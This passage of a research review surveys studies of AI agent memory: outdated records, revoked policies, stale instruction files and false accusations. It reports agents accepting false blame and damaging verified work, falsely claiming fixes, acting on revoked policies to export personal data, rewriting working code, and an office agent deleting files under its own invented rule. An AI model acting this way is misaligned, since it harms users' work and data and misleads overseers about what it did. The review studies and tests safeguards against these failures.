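To find out why a memory system helps so little, Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested. LightMem compared each new statement with the three most similar records in its store. These included the outdated record in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of those outdated records as needing an update. The old records then stayed in the store with the new ones. On the false-premise questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time but still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases.

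The models without a memory system may have a similar weakness. In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on one part of a text while processing another. They found only a weak connection from the new statement back to the old one. The models seemed to choose between the two statements when asked a question, instead of reconciling them beforehand. Attention to the new statement was relatively higher when the models answered practical requests correctly, but this doesn't prove that it caused the correct answers.

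CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, does the reconciling when it saves a record:

1. It extracts from each new conversation any statement that could change what it knows about the user.
2. It gathers the old records that the change might affect. These include records on the same subject, records on subjects that a language model considers related, and a limited number from the rest of the store.
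3. A language model makes one of four decisions about each old record: keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system uses only active records as current facts. It treats stale ones as history and blocks any premise that depends on them.

The "unknown" label is useful because evidence against an old belief often doesn't supply a new one. The broken leg rules out cycling, but the user hasn't said whether they now take the bus or work from home. Similarly, the auditors' visit shows that the tenders matter but not what "tidy" means, so the office agent should stop applying the 90-day rule and ask.

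CUPMEM's second step does a similar job to a truth maintenance system, but it doesn't need recorded justifications, because a language model infers which notes depend on a change when the change arrives. If the model infers wrongly, it could leave a note in force after the fact it depends on has changed, or retire a note that is still valid.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On practical requests it reached only 32% and 43%, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. So a weak model didn't plan well even with a good record of what still holds. The main results don't include CUPMEM with a stronger model.

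Two other experiments support keeping stale records away from the model, at least if the model is small. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Turowski (2026) gave models four retrieved statements, including the current version of a fact. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user recalled an old preference and explicitly called it no longer current. Moving that remark closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, but GPT-4o never gave the outdated answer.

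A separate question is how much evidence a system should need before it stops relying on a record. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that waits for repeated evidence. In its example, a user who has always loved parties skips one invitation, and the system leaves the profile unchanged. It updates the profile only after the user says in several later conversations that they prefer being alone. Waiting makes sense for tastes, because a single exception is weak evidence that they have changed. It would be harmful for the office agent, which would keep deleting files while it waited for a second hint.

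### Accusing an agent of an error it did not make

An agent that too readily interprets what people write as a correction may undo good work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this in September with 365 tasks in six domains. In some tasks, the agent inherited correct work and saved evidence that it was correct, as it might after compaction or a handover. In others, the agent did and verified the work itself in the same session. It then received a message or file containing a false claim that the work had caused a later problem, with no instructions for fixing it.

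One task involves a certificate, the file that lets a browser verify a website's identity. The folder contains the correct certificate setting and the ticket that approved it. An infrastructure leader then blames this setting for a mismatch and tells the agent to sort it out. The facts that would refute the claim are on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent can't open. In every task, the agent can find good reasons to keep the work but can't settle the accusation with what it can access. The right response is to leave the work in place and ask for the missing evidence.

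Mao and colleagues measured four things:

- The acceptance rate is the share of runs in which the agent accepted the accusation at least partly.
- The damage rate is the share of runs in which at least one later event failed because of the agent's changes. For the certificate, the events were 60 attempts to connect to the website, which a program replayed on the final state.
- Average harm is the average share of these events that failed, with undamaged runs counting as zero.
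- An agent made full use of the evidence if it cited evidence for its decision before changing anything.

The researchers used a language model to label the transcripts for acceptance and use of evidence. Its labels matched those of experts in 85.0% and 88.3% of the audited runs, respectively. The two measures of damage don't depend on these labels. The table covers nine of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code.

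| Model | Acceptance rate | Damage rate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 18.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 50.6% |

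When damage occurred, it was also more severe with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Sonnet. About four fifths of the later events failed in GPT-5.6 Sol's damaging runs, compared with about half in Sonnet's. These shares are average harm divided by the damage rate.

Sonnet, Opus and GLM-5.2 damaged work more than twice as often as they accepted blame, so a user who read only their replies would miss much of the problem. Opus cited the evidence for the work and then damaged it in 11.5% of all its runs, which is more than half of its damaging runs. In 95% of its damaging runs, Qwen3.5-9B confessed first and then made the change.

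In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that the website needed the setting, then deleted the setting and took the site off its secure connection. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the provider to check.

Across all 14 models, agents used evidence to resist false accusations about 7 percentage points less often when they had finished and verified the work in the same session than when they had inherited it. The ten models with the best overall scores did worse on work they had just finished, while the four weakest did better. The comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks also differ in content, but it suggests that an agent shouldn't rely on remembering that it checked something. A saved approval may be more reliable.

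### Accusations in project files and delegated work

The source of the accusation affected the results. When the accusation was part of the project's context, such as an instruction file, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. When it came with the authority of a manager, average harm reached 35.8%, the highest average for any kind of pressure.

Harm was also high when the work ran through subagents (36.1%) or through a loop that kept the agent going until it met a goal (36.8%), but only 12.1% in tasks that tested long continuation. In one delegation task, a teammate blamed wrong financial totals on the agent's earlier change to the calculations. The calculations were right. Kimi K3 replied that they had not got worse, but Qwen3.5-9B said it had fixed the problem.

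Mao and colleagues think that agents in these settings treat the destructive change as the next step in the job. Delegation could make this more likely if a parent agent turns a doubtful accusation into a firm order, because the subagent then sees only the order. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, since the delegation tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

The surrounding program also affected how often some models damaged work. Grok 4.5 did so in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent, though it missed the evidence about equally often in both. MiniMax-M3 did best in Hermes, where its damage rate fell from 41.7% to 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 48% and 50% in all four programs, but the other two models' results show that a developer can't assume a result from one program will carry over to another.

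### Measuring both errors

Neither main experiment can show whether an agent recognises corrections well, because each tests only one kind of error. Chao and colleagues' scenarios all contain a real change, so a memory system that retired old records at any hint of change could do well on many of the questions. In Mao and colleagues' test, every accusation is false, so an agent that never altered finished work would have a damage rate of zero, even if it also ignored justified complaints. A developer who tuned an agent on only one of these tests might make the other error worse.

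However, the same model can miss implied changes and also give in to false accusations without checking them, so the two errors aren't simply opposite ends of one scale. Qwen3.5-9B, which appears in both experiments, scored 14.6% on the implied changes and damaged correct work in 60% of runs after a false accusation.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares eight models' judgments about whether an argument should change someone's mind with human labels, and counts errors in both directions. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by holding its position where people had changed theirs (30.9%, against 13.4% for giving way where people hadn't). Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly erred by giving way (37.6%, against 8.0% for holding its position). The labels record what persuaded people, which may not be what was true, so they are an imperfect standard for an agent.

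A better test would send an agent the same complaint in two versions of a task, one where the complaint is justified and one where it isn't, and count a success only if the agent responds correctly in both. *PairPref* (2026) has 1,227 similar pairs for stored preferences, in which a preference should shape the answer in one situation but not the other. Eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. They would have scored much higher if they had been scored only on the situations that called for the preference.

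### Checking a correction before acting on it

When a message casts doubt on the agent's interpretation, the agent can start by rereading the original request without looking at the plan it based on that request. *AhaPro* (2026) tested something similar with picture puzzles. Two Qwen models had reached a wrong answer and then received evidence against it. Removing their earlier reasoning, while keeping the puzzle and the evidence, made them 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to stick with the wrong answer. It raised the share of right answers only slightly and led to more errors on puzzles the models had solved correctly. Rereading "keep the shared drive tidy" in this way could therefore make the office agent less likely to stick with the 90-day rule without helping it work out what the user meant.

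Another check is to inspect the current state of whatever the message is about, but agents often don't do this unprompted. *BlindToChange* (2026) pairs a direct question about whether someone has died or left office with a request for a shortlist that could plausibly include that person. Agents could find the change when asked about it directly, but often didn't look when asked only for the shortlist. In the office, reading the invoicing program's error message would take a minute and might reveal the licence problem.

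Requiring evidence before a destructive step had a large effect in Mao and colleagues' experiment. They tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together damaged work in 41.9% of runs without any:

| Safeguard | Acceptance rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| A written rule: find new, checkable evidence in the workspace before reversing verified work | 17.3% | 13.2% |
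| A gate that blocks destructive steps until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the transcript shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 18.5% | 10.8% |

Because every accusation was false, these results don't show how often the safeguards would block a justified correction. The written rule is especially unsuited to misread instructions because it counts only evidence in the workspace, and only the user knows what "tidy" meant. Under this rule, the office agent could refuse to restore the deleted files because nothing on the drive proves that deleting them was wrong. The gate handles this better, since the user can confirm.

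A user knows best what they meant by an instruction, but may easily be wrong about why a program has stopped working. The agent should therefore normally believe a user who says "I never meant deletion", but should investigate if the user says "your folders broke the invoicing".

When neither the request nor the drive shows what the user wants, the agent has to ask, and the models tested so far seldom do. *iPrefBench* (2026) contains 130 phone tasks, more than half of which include a requirement that only the user can supply. Claude Opus 5 asked the user about 44% of these requirements, and five other models asked about between 11% and 26% of them. A good question would prompt the user to give the kind of sentence that helped so much in Li and colleagues' experiment.

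A model may adopt whatever answer it is given, right or wrong. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B stayed wrong on 81 questions, and resetting the chat corrected none of them. Giving it the right answer corrected them, but giving it a wrong answer also replaced answers that had been right. The office agent should therefore ask a question that the user knows the answer to, such as "Should I move these files or delete them?", rather than "Did I do this wrong?"

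## Experiments on stored records: revoked policies and outdated instruction files

Suppose the office agent asks whether to move files or delete them, the user tells it to move them, and the agent saves the answer. On Monday, a new session starts with an empty context window. The correction is available to the agent only if the program supplies the saved answer, and the same store may still contain the 90-day rule.

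### How a correction reaches the next session

A correction has to pass through four steps:

1. The agent or its memory system writes a record, such as "File documents in the right folders and never delete them."
2. The system looks for older records on the same subject. If it finds the 90-day rule, it can delete it, overwrite it, mark it as no longer valid, or leave it alone.
3. In a later session, the program searches the store and puts the highest-ranked records into the context window.
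4. The model reads these records and chooses what to do.

Most stores rank records by how similar their text is to the query, which doesn't show which record is current. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this kind of ranking in November with facts that had changed over the years, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of 468 questions. The old and new statements both name the cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

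Some systems therefore label each record with a key that identifies what it is about, and let a new record replace an old one with the same key. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) compared two stores built from the same facts. The store with keys put outdated values into none of 1,200 prompts, while the store without keys put them into 70.3%.

Keys help only if the system detects that two records have the same subject. In one of Murshed's tests, a system that identified subjects by their full names ranked the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, the figure fell to 16.9%. The office agent's two rules have even less in common, since one is about files nobody has opened for 90 days and the other is about putting documents in the right folders, so a system could easily keep both.

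### Revoked policies in five memory systems

Soft revocation marks outdated records as invalid but keeps them, so that people can later see what the agent believed and when. The mark prevents a relapse only if something acts on it when the agent searches the store. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested whether this happens in five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

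They wrote nine scenarios. In eight, the store contains an old policy that permits something harmful and a newer policy that forbids it. For example, the old policy lets the agent send personal data to outside vendors. The ninth has a stored command to grant someone access. The researchers loaded the records in two ways:

- With direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed this.
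- With indirect insertion, they gave the system ordinary text describing the change, and the system had to work out for itself that the old policy no longer applied.

An agent then received an ordinary request, such as to decide whether to allow an export. The program usually retrieved ten records from the store and gave the agent their text without dates or validity marks, as applications normally do. The agent chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each ran every scenario ten times.

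This design separates a property of the store, whether it returns the revoked policy, from a property of the model, whether it acts on what it receives. The stores behaved as follows:

| System | After direct insertion | After indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Kept the old policy with its mark and returned it | Marked the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Kept the old policy with an expiry date and withheld it by default | Kept both policies and marked none |
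| langmem | Deleted the old policy | Kept both policies and marked none |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | Kept both policies and marked none |
| Zep | Not tested, because its interface can't write a revoked record | Marked the old policy in 6 of 9 scenarios but didn't pass the mark on |

Shen and colleagues found three ways in which enforcement fails:

- The system never records the revocation. This happened in mem0, langmem and cognee after indirect insertion.
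- The system records the revocation but hides it from the application. Zep returns the old policy without its mark, so a developer can't filter it out.
- The system records the revocation and shows it to the application, but the search ignores it. Graphiti does this by default. mem0 did it only after the researchers switched off the filter it comes with.

They correctly conclude that no system enforces revocation in every case, but mem0's default settings did withhold every policy that someone had explicitly marked as expired. Mem0 was weaker at recognising from ordinary text that a policy had changed. This weakness matters more to users of an office agent than how it handles marked policies, because they correct the agent in ordinary text.

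### How often agents acted on a revoked policy

After direct insertion, Graphiti and the altered version of mem0 returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (44.2% with Graphiti and 42.1% with the altered mem0). They never took it when mem0's filter was on and the data were the same.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. Other pairs might rank differently, since the researchers wrote both policies in each scenario. But the 90-day rule may have the same advantage, since "delete any file unopened for 90 days" is more definite than most explanations of what "tidy" means.

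All nine models sometimes took the unsafe action, from 15.0% of trials for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.5 took it in 33.3% of trials and Grok-4 in 52.2%. The prompt contained two contradictory policies and no information about which was current, so better reasoning couldn't determine which one to follow.

The scenario made a larger difference. Agents allowed the export of personal data in 94.4% of trials but never deleted audit logs. In the five scenarios where the system prompt also prohibited the unsafe action, agents took it in 12.9% of trials, compared with 81.0% in the other four. The two groups involved different actions, so the prohibition doesn't necessarily explain the gap. Most of the violations in the five scenarios with a prohibition came from one about deleting backups, where the prohibition allowed an exception.

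The researchers also tried several safeguards on the same two systems:

| Safeguard | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check that blocks the chosen action if it conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes records marked as revoked before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction did little because the agent couldn't identify which fact had been superseded. The check on the chosen action let many unsafe actions through, even though the researchers gave it information it wouldn't realistically have about which texts had been revoked.

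The 43% figure comes from a setup in which the old policy was certain to reach the agent, but the danger depends heavily on the system and the task. With indirect insertion, which is closer to an ordinary correction, agents took the unsafe action in 10.0% of trials with Graphiti and 44.9% with Zep. The Zep rate was about the same as with the marked records. In a further test on Graphiti, agents had realistic dummy tools instead of a choice between two options. They used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs, and filtering out the revoked policy cut this to 2.2%.

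Even a perfect filter for revoked policies can fail if the agent has already acted on one and saved its decision, because the saved decision is a new record that nobody has revoked. When the researchers stored such decisions explicitly, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs despite the filter. Graphiti's ordinary process for saving text kept only 12% of these decisions, so how often this happens depends on how the agent stores its notes.

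### A guard between the store and the agent

Shen and colleagues built a guard that a developer can place between an agent and any of these systems. It inspects the records returned by each search in two stages:

1. It withholds every record that the system has marked as revoked.
2. Among the rest, it looks for pairs of records that seem to concern the same subject and contradict each other. The records must share enough words, and there must be a sign of conflict, such as a pair of opposites, different quantities, or a "not" in only one of them. It then withholds the older record.

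The guard reports the records it withholds and deletes nothing. If it can't determine which of two conflicting records is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version instead treated the higher-ranked record as current. On a store without dates, that version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

Where the system had marked the old policy and showed the mark, the final version of the guard eliminated unsafe actions, as the simple filter had. This result is weak evidence about its design, because the guard's first stage checks the same mark as the filter. The second stage had mixed results after indirect insertion. It reduced unsafe actions to zero in both versions of mem0, where the rates with the filter had been 0.6% and 3.0%. With Zep, the rate fell from 44.9% to 38.9%, because the guard caught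 only 4 of 14 revoked records. Zep splits one policy into several records and revokes only some of them. With cognee and Graphiti, the guard was slightly worse than no safeguard.

The guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records after indirect insertion, or one in six. An office agent could lose valid instructions this way. The guard would probably miss the 90-day rule too, since the old and new rules share hardly any words. It might work better if the user's correction repeated the old rule's wording, for example "Do not delete files that nobody has opened for 90 days."

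### Old facts next to new ones

When the memory system returns both the correction and the outdated record, small models often choose the outdated one, as Poikarayil and colleagues found in October in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the search returned about 34 statements instead of four, even though the newest version of the fact was always among them. With a longer history of facts, it fell from 69% to 58%. Retrieving more of the office agent's notes to make sure the correction is included could therefore make the agent less likely to use it.

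Some of this may come from the models' general knowledge. In the test, the memory contains a statement that the capital of France is Paris, followed by a "correction" to Harare. A model that answers Paris could be relying on the outdated statement or on its training. The test also covered only two small models from one family.

Murshed used real changes and found an even larger effect. The experiment compared two versions of a store, one that had removed outdated statements and one that still returned them further down the list. Both returned the same statement first for all 468 questions, and that statement was current for 98.9% of them. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the first store and 32.7% with the second. The larger GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%. A developer who checked only the top search result would have judged the two stores equally good.

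Adding the year to each statement almost eliminated the difference. Qwen then scored 98.3% with both stores, and GLM scored 97.2% and 95.7%. Passing dates to the model is an easy fix for facts that change over time, if the dates are right and the newest statement is always the valid one. But a misreading could make the newest statement wrong. If the office agent wrote a new note based on the 90-day rule the day after the user's correction, the wrong note would have the later date.

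### When memory is worse than no memory

An agent may sometimes do better without any memory, since outdated records can mislead it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues showed this in *TEPA* (August 2026) with a series of 160 tasks in which the agent had to choose the right tool. The right choice stayed much the same for the first 80 tasks, reversed without announcement for the next 40, and then changed back. During the reversal, an agent that kept every record active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded in 30.9%.

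Their method, TEPA, raised this to 95.0%. It groups records by key and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts each one. If a record has s supporting and f contradicting observations, TEPA estimates the probability that the record is still valid as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). It revokes the record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradicting ones to fall below 0.3, so TEPA also revokes a record when its success rate over recent uses drops below 34%, once there have been at least three. It moves revoked records to an archive that ordinary searches skip, and it can restore them if the evidence changes again.

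| Test | Keep everything active | No memory | Keep only the latest value | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools, during the reversal | 21.0% | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real files and tools, during the reversal | 20.3% | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences, during the reversal | 13.8% | 83.7% | not given | 87.2% |
| Questions about a changed fact | 58.3% | not given | 89.0% | 89.0% |

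Keeping only the latest value failed in the tool tests because that system saved a choice only after it had worked, so while the old choice kept failing, the agent had nothing to replace it with. In the last test, the new facts were stated outright, and keeping only the latest value did as well as TEPA.

Fixed rules chose the actions in the first three tests, so these results show how the memory methods behave, not how a language model would use them. In the preference test, Zhou and colleagues used a version of TEPA that also tries out a new record before relying on it. Over the whole test, this version did no better than having no memory. TEPA also depends on correct keys, and its success during the reversal dropped from 95.0% to 77.7% when 20% of them were wrong. On questions that combined several facts, TEPA scored 4%, compared with 8% for keeping everything. With a very long history,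 TEPA scored 0% and keeping everything scored 35%.

TEPA's counting is meant for evidence an agent gathers from its own results. It would handle a direct correction poorly, because the user shouldn't have to object three times before the office agent stops deleting files. The agent's own results might even support the 90-day rule, since every deletion would technically succeed.

### When an instruction file contradicts the work

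An agent receives the instruction file in every new session without searching for it, but someone has to keep the file up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, October 2026) tested what agents do when the file does not match the project.

The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. For example, every existing module used a logging library, but the file specified a plain print command for reporting progress. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention. In about half of them, the researchers swapped which convention was in the code and which was in the file, so that an agent's general preference for one wouldn't affect the result. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature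 to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. It changed working code to fit the file in 20 runs, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

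Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had found the same preference in August, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. When the code contradicted the written standard, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even where this produced worse code. They chose the better form every time with a correct standard and a third of the time with no standard. They never chose it when the standard prescribed the worse form, so an outdated file was worse than no file.

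Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The program presents the instruction file as an instruction, whereas the agent sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that a sentence on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code.

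Their fix is one sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all projects. Under this instruction, agents should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and report each inconsistency. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported the conflicts in every run. No agent rewrote existing code, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

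The sentence works because it gives the agent an instruction to follow the code, so the agent no longer has to choose between an instruction and tool output. But it relies on the code being right, which was true in all 40 projects because the researchers had built them that way. If a team had just adopted a new convention and updated the file before converting its code, agents following the same sentence would keep using the old convention.

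A rule like this would do harm on the shared drive, because the existing practice there is the result of the agent's own deletions. The user's written correction should take precedence over the state of the drive. Choosing a rule requires knowing which source is out of date, and an agent that notices a conflict should ask if it doesn't know.

### Correcting a line and deleting it

Giving the file priority doesn't always cause lasting damage. For *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (November 2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects, each pointing to a file or folder that had since moved. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix bugs and compared three versions of each line across 732 runs. The table shows how often an agent used the outdated path.

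| Outdated line | Left as it was | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 runs | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. A missing folder causes an error, or at least an odd result, so the agents usually found the right one within a few steps. An outdated coding convention produces neither, which probably explains why Xu and Wu saw more lasting effects. The location line did no harm because none of the tasks required it.

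A successful bug fix could still hide a problem with testing. The outdated test command ran no tests, but the program reported success because of how the agents shortened its output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this line, the first check of the repaired code tested nothing.

Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. When the procedure was deleted, agents in 20 runs guessed the old folder from the way the project was organised. When the test command was deleted, Sonnet took as many steps as it did with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. The office agent may likewise reconstruct a deleted 90-day rule, so the user should replace the rule with "tidy means filing, not deleting".

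The agent can't be relied on to make such a correction unprompted. Agents followed an outdated line in the instruction file to the wrong place in 133 runs, and reported the mismatch at the end of only 21 of them. No agent edited the file in any of the 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, not to maintain documentation, but most of an office agent's tasks don't include maintaining documentation either.

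### Deleting, overwriting, marking or retiring a record

A developer who wants corrections to last has four main options for the old record. One is to retire it, which means moving it to an archive that ordinary searches skip, as TEPA does.

| Method | What an audit can find later | Recovery if the correction was wrong | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old record | Nothing, unless there is a separate log | Someone has to supply the content again | The agent reconstructs the old rule |
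| Overwrite it with the new one | Only the new version, unless the system keeps earlier ones | As for deletion | A wrong match destroys an unrelated record |
| Mark it as revoked | The old record and its mark | Remove the mark | Searches return the old record |
| Retire it to an archive | The old record and, ideally, the reason for retiring it | Move it back | The agent needs a separate search to answer questions about the past |

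Deleting or overwriting an outdated record prevents later searches from returning it, but both methods depend on a language model to choose the right record. Murshed tested a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and can rewrite or delete them. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, a second model answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the resulting store. When Qwen2.5-14B made them, the system deleted facts about people who weren't mentioned in the new fact, and the store could no longer return any version of 13.3% of the facts in the test.

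*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that records a client's budget as $30,000 and later changes it to $50,000. A week later, the user says the increase was a mistake. If the agent has overwritten the first figure, it can't restore it. Keeping both figures in a plain list isn't enough either, because the agent also needs a record that $50,000 replaced $30,000. In Qin and Lu's test, a store that kept old values and recorded what replaced them recovered from every mistaken change, while one that overwrote old values recovered from none. This result follows almost directly from the two designs.

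The benefits of keeping history disappear if old records stay active. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) kept all the original observations but chose which to show the model for each question. When replaced facts could still be selected alongside current ones, accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points on three tests. Their full system could still use the old facts to answer questions about the past, such as where someone used to work.

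Showing the model more old records doesn't always help, even with questions about the past. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), the system answered 79 of 81 questions about previous values correctly when the new record mentioned the old value in a sentence, but 72 when it displayed the replaced records separately. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that merging similar records to save space discarded details needed for later questions, so its final design keeps facts separate and retires only those that a newer fact contradicts.

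For most purposes, retiring a record therefore seems better than only marking it. Retiring keeps the history for audit and recovery without relying on every application to check the mark. But it takes more storage, and someone still has to decide who may search the archive.

The record should also include the reason it is no longer valid. *TGMS* (2026), a database design for agents, has one operation for a fact that was right until the world changed and another for a record that was wrong from the start. Qin and Lu similarly distinguish replaced values from contradicted ones. If the office agent's store records only that the filing rule replaced the 90-day rule, an agent that later reviews the week-one deletions could conclude that they need no repair.

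The reason for withdrawing a record also matters for recovery. Qin and Lu's system normally responds to a withdrawn record by reinstating the one it replaced, which is right for the client's budget. But if the user later withdrew the filing rule to write a better one, the system shouldn't bring back the 90-day rule in the meantime.

There is less evidence about such cases than about changed facts. Murshed's test explicitly excludes retractions that declare an earlier statement wrong, and key-based methods update only records with the same key. If the 90-day rule is stored under the key "how to tidy the drive" and the agent's note about the nightly backup is stored under "backup", retiring the rule would leave the note active.

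## Experiments on lessons an agent wrote for itself

A user can withdraw a policy by naming it and correct an instruction file by opening it, but the office agent wrote the 90-day rule itself, and the user has never seen it. Many agents save conclusions like this, including rules for doing a job, step-by-step workflows, and guesses about the people they work for. Developers encourage this because an agent that writes down what worked may do better next time without further training.

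These lessons are harder to correct than instructions. A user who doesn't know that a lesson exists can complain only about its results, and someone then has to trace the complaint back to the lesson. There is also no earlier message to revoke, so a system that looks for a new statement to replace an old one may find no match. A lesson may also look like harmless advice about method when it depends on an interpretation of the task. For example, "Sort by last-opened date before tidying" makes sense only if tidying has something to do with old files.

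### Guesses about the user

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) measured how often models make such guesses. It gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A judge model classed 35% to 49% of the claims about the person as stereotypes or inventions, depending on the model. It agreed with a human on this distinction for 95% of 400 claims. The tasks explain part of the rate, which was 58% for describing the home and 27% for choosing a gift, since nobody can describe a stranger's home without inventing something.

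A smaller pilot tracked the guesses after models had saved them. Each model kept a profile of a user and updated it after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their entries between rounds. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round seven.

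The pilot had only two users. Its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which accounts for some of the growth, since sixteen messages can't have contained many direct contradictions. Even the trip to the city is a strong hint rather than a direct contradiction. Under the same prompt, two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-8B, removed 82% and 70% of their entries per round. That wouldn't help a user either, because a model that replaces most of its notes each round could easily lose a correction.

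When the researchers asked the models directly what they could infer about a person, the judge faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers. An agent could therefore list its assumptions carefully when asked and still work from much looser ones. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored statement as something the user said, something the model inferred from evidence, or something it generated without evidence.

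### How repeated rewriting damages a lesson

In many memory systems, a model merges the agent's new lessons with its old ones after each task or batch of tasks and rewrites the result, a process called consolidation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) showed that consolidation can ruin lessons that came from correct work.

One of their tests used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 chosen puzzles without a memory. It then went through them repeatedly, and after each puzzle it could see the correct solution while updating its memory. After ten rounds it solved only about 54% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

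The contrast was smaller when the researchers repeated the test ten times. Step-by-step updates averaged 56%, and updates from the whole set averaged 70%. The starting score of 100% is also a little misleading, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved. A larger comparison with 33 puzzles gives a better estimate of the damage. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The last two figures both come from runs with a memory, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the drop between them.

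Using stronger models and giving them more control over their notes didn't prevent the decline. Four models worked in a coding agent that let them inspect, revise and delete their own notes. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%, which was lower than its score without notes.

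Zhang and colleagues restricted how GPT-5.4 could change its memory to find out which part of an update causes the harm. The table shows the model's accuracy on new puzzles after 400 updates. It scored 38.6% with no memory.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
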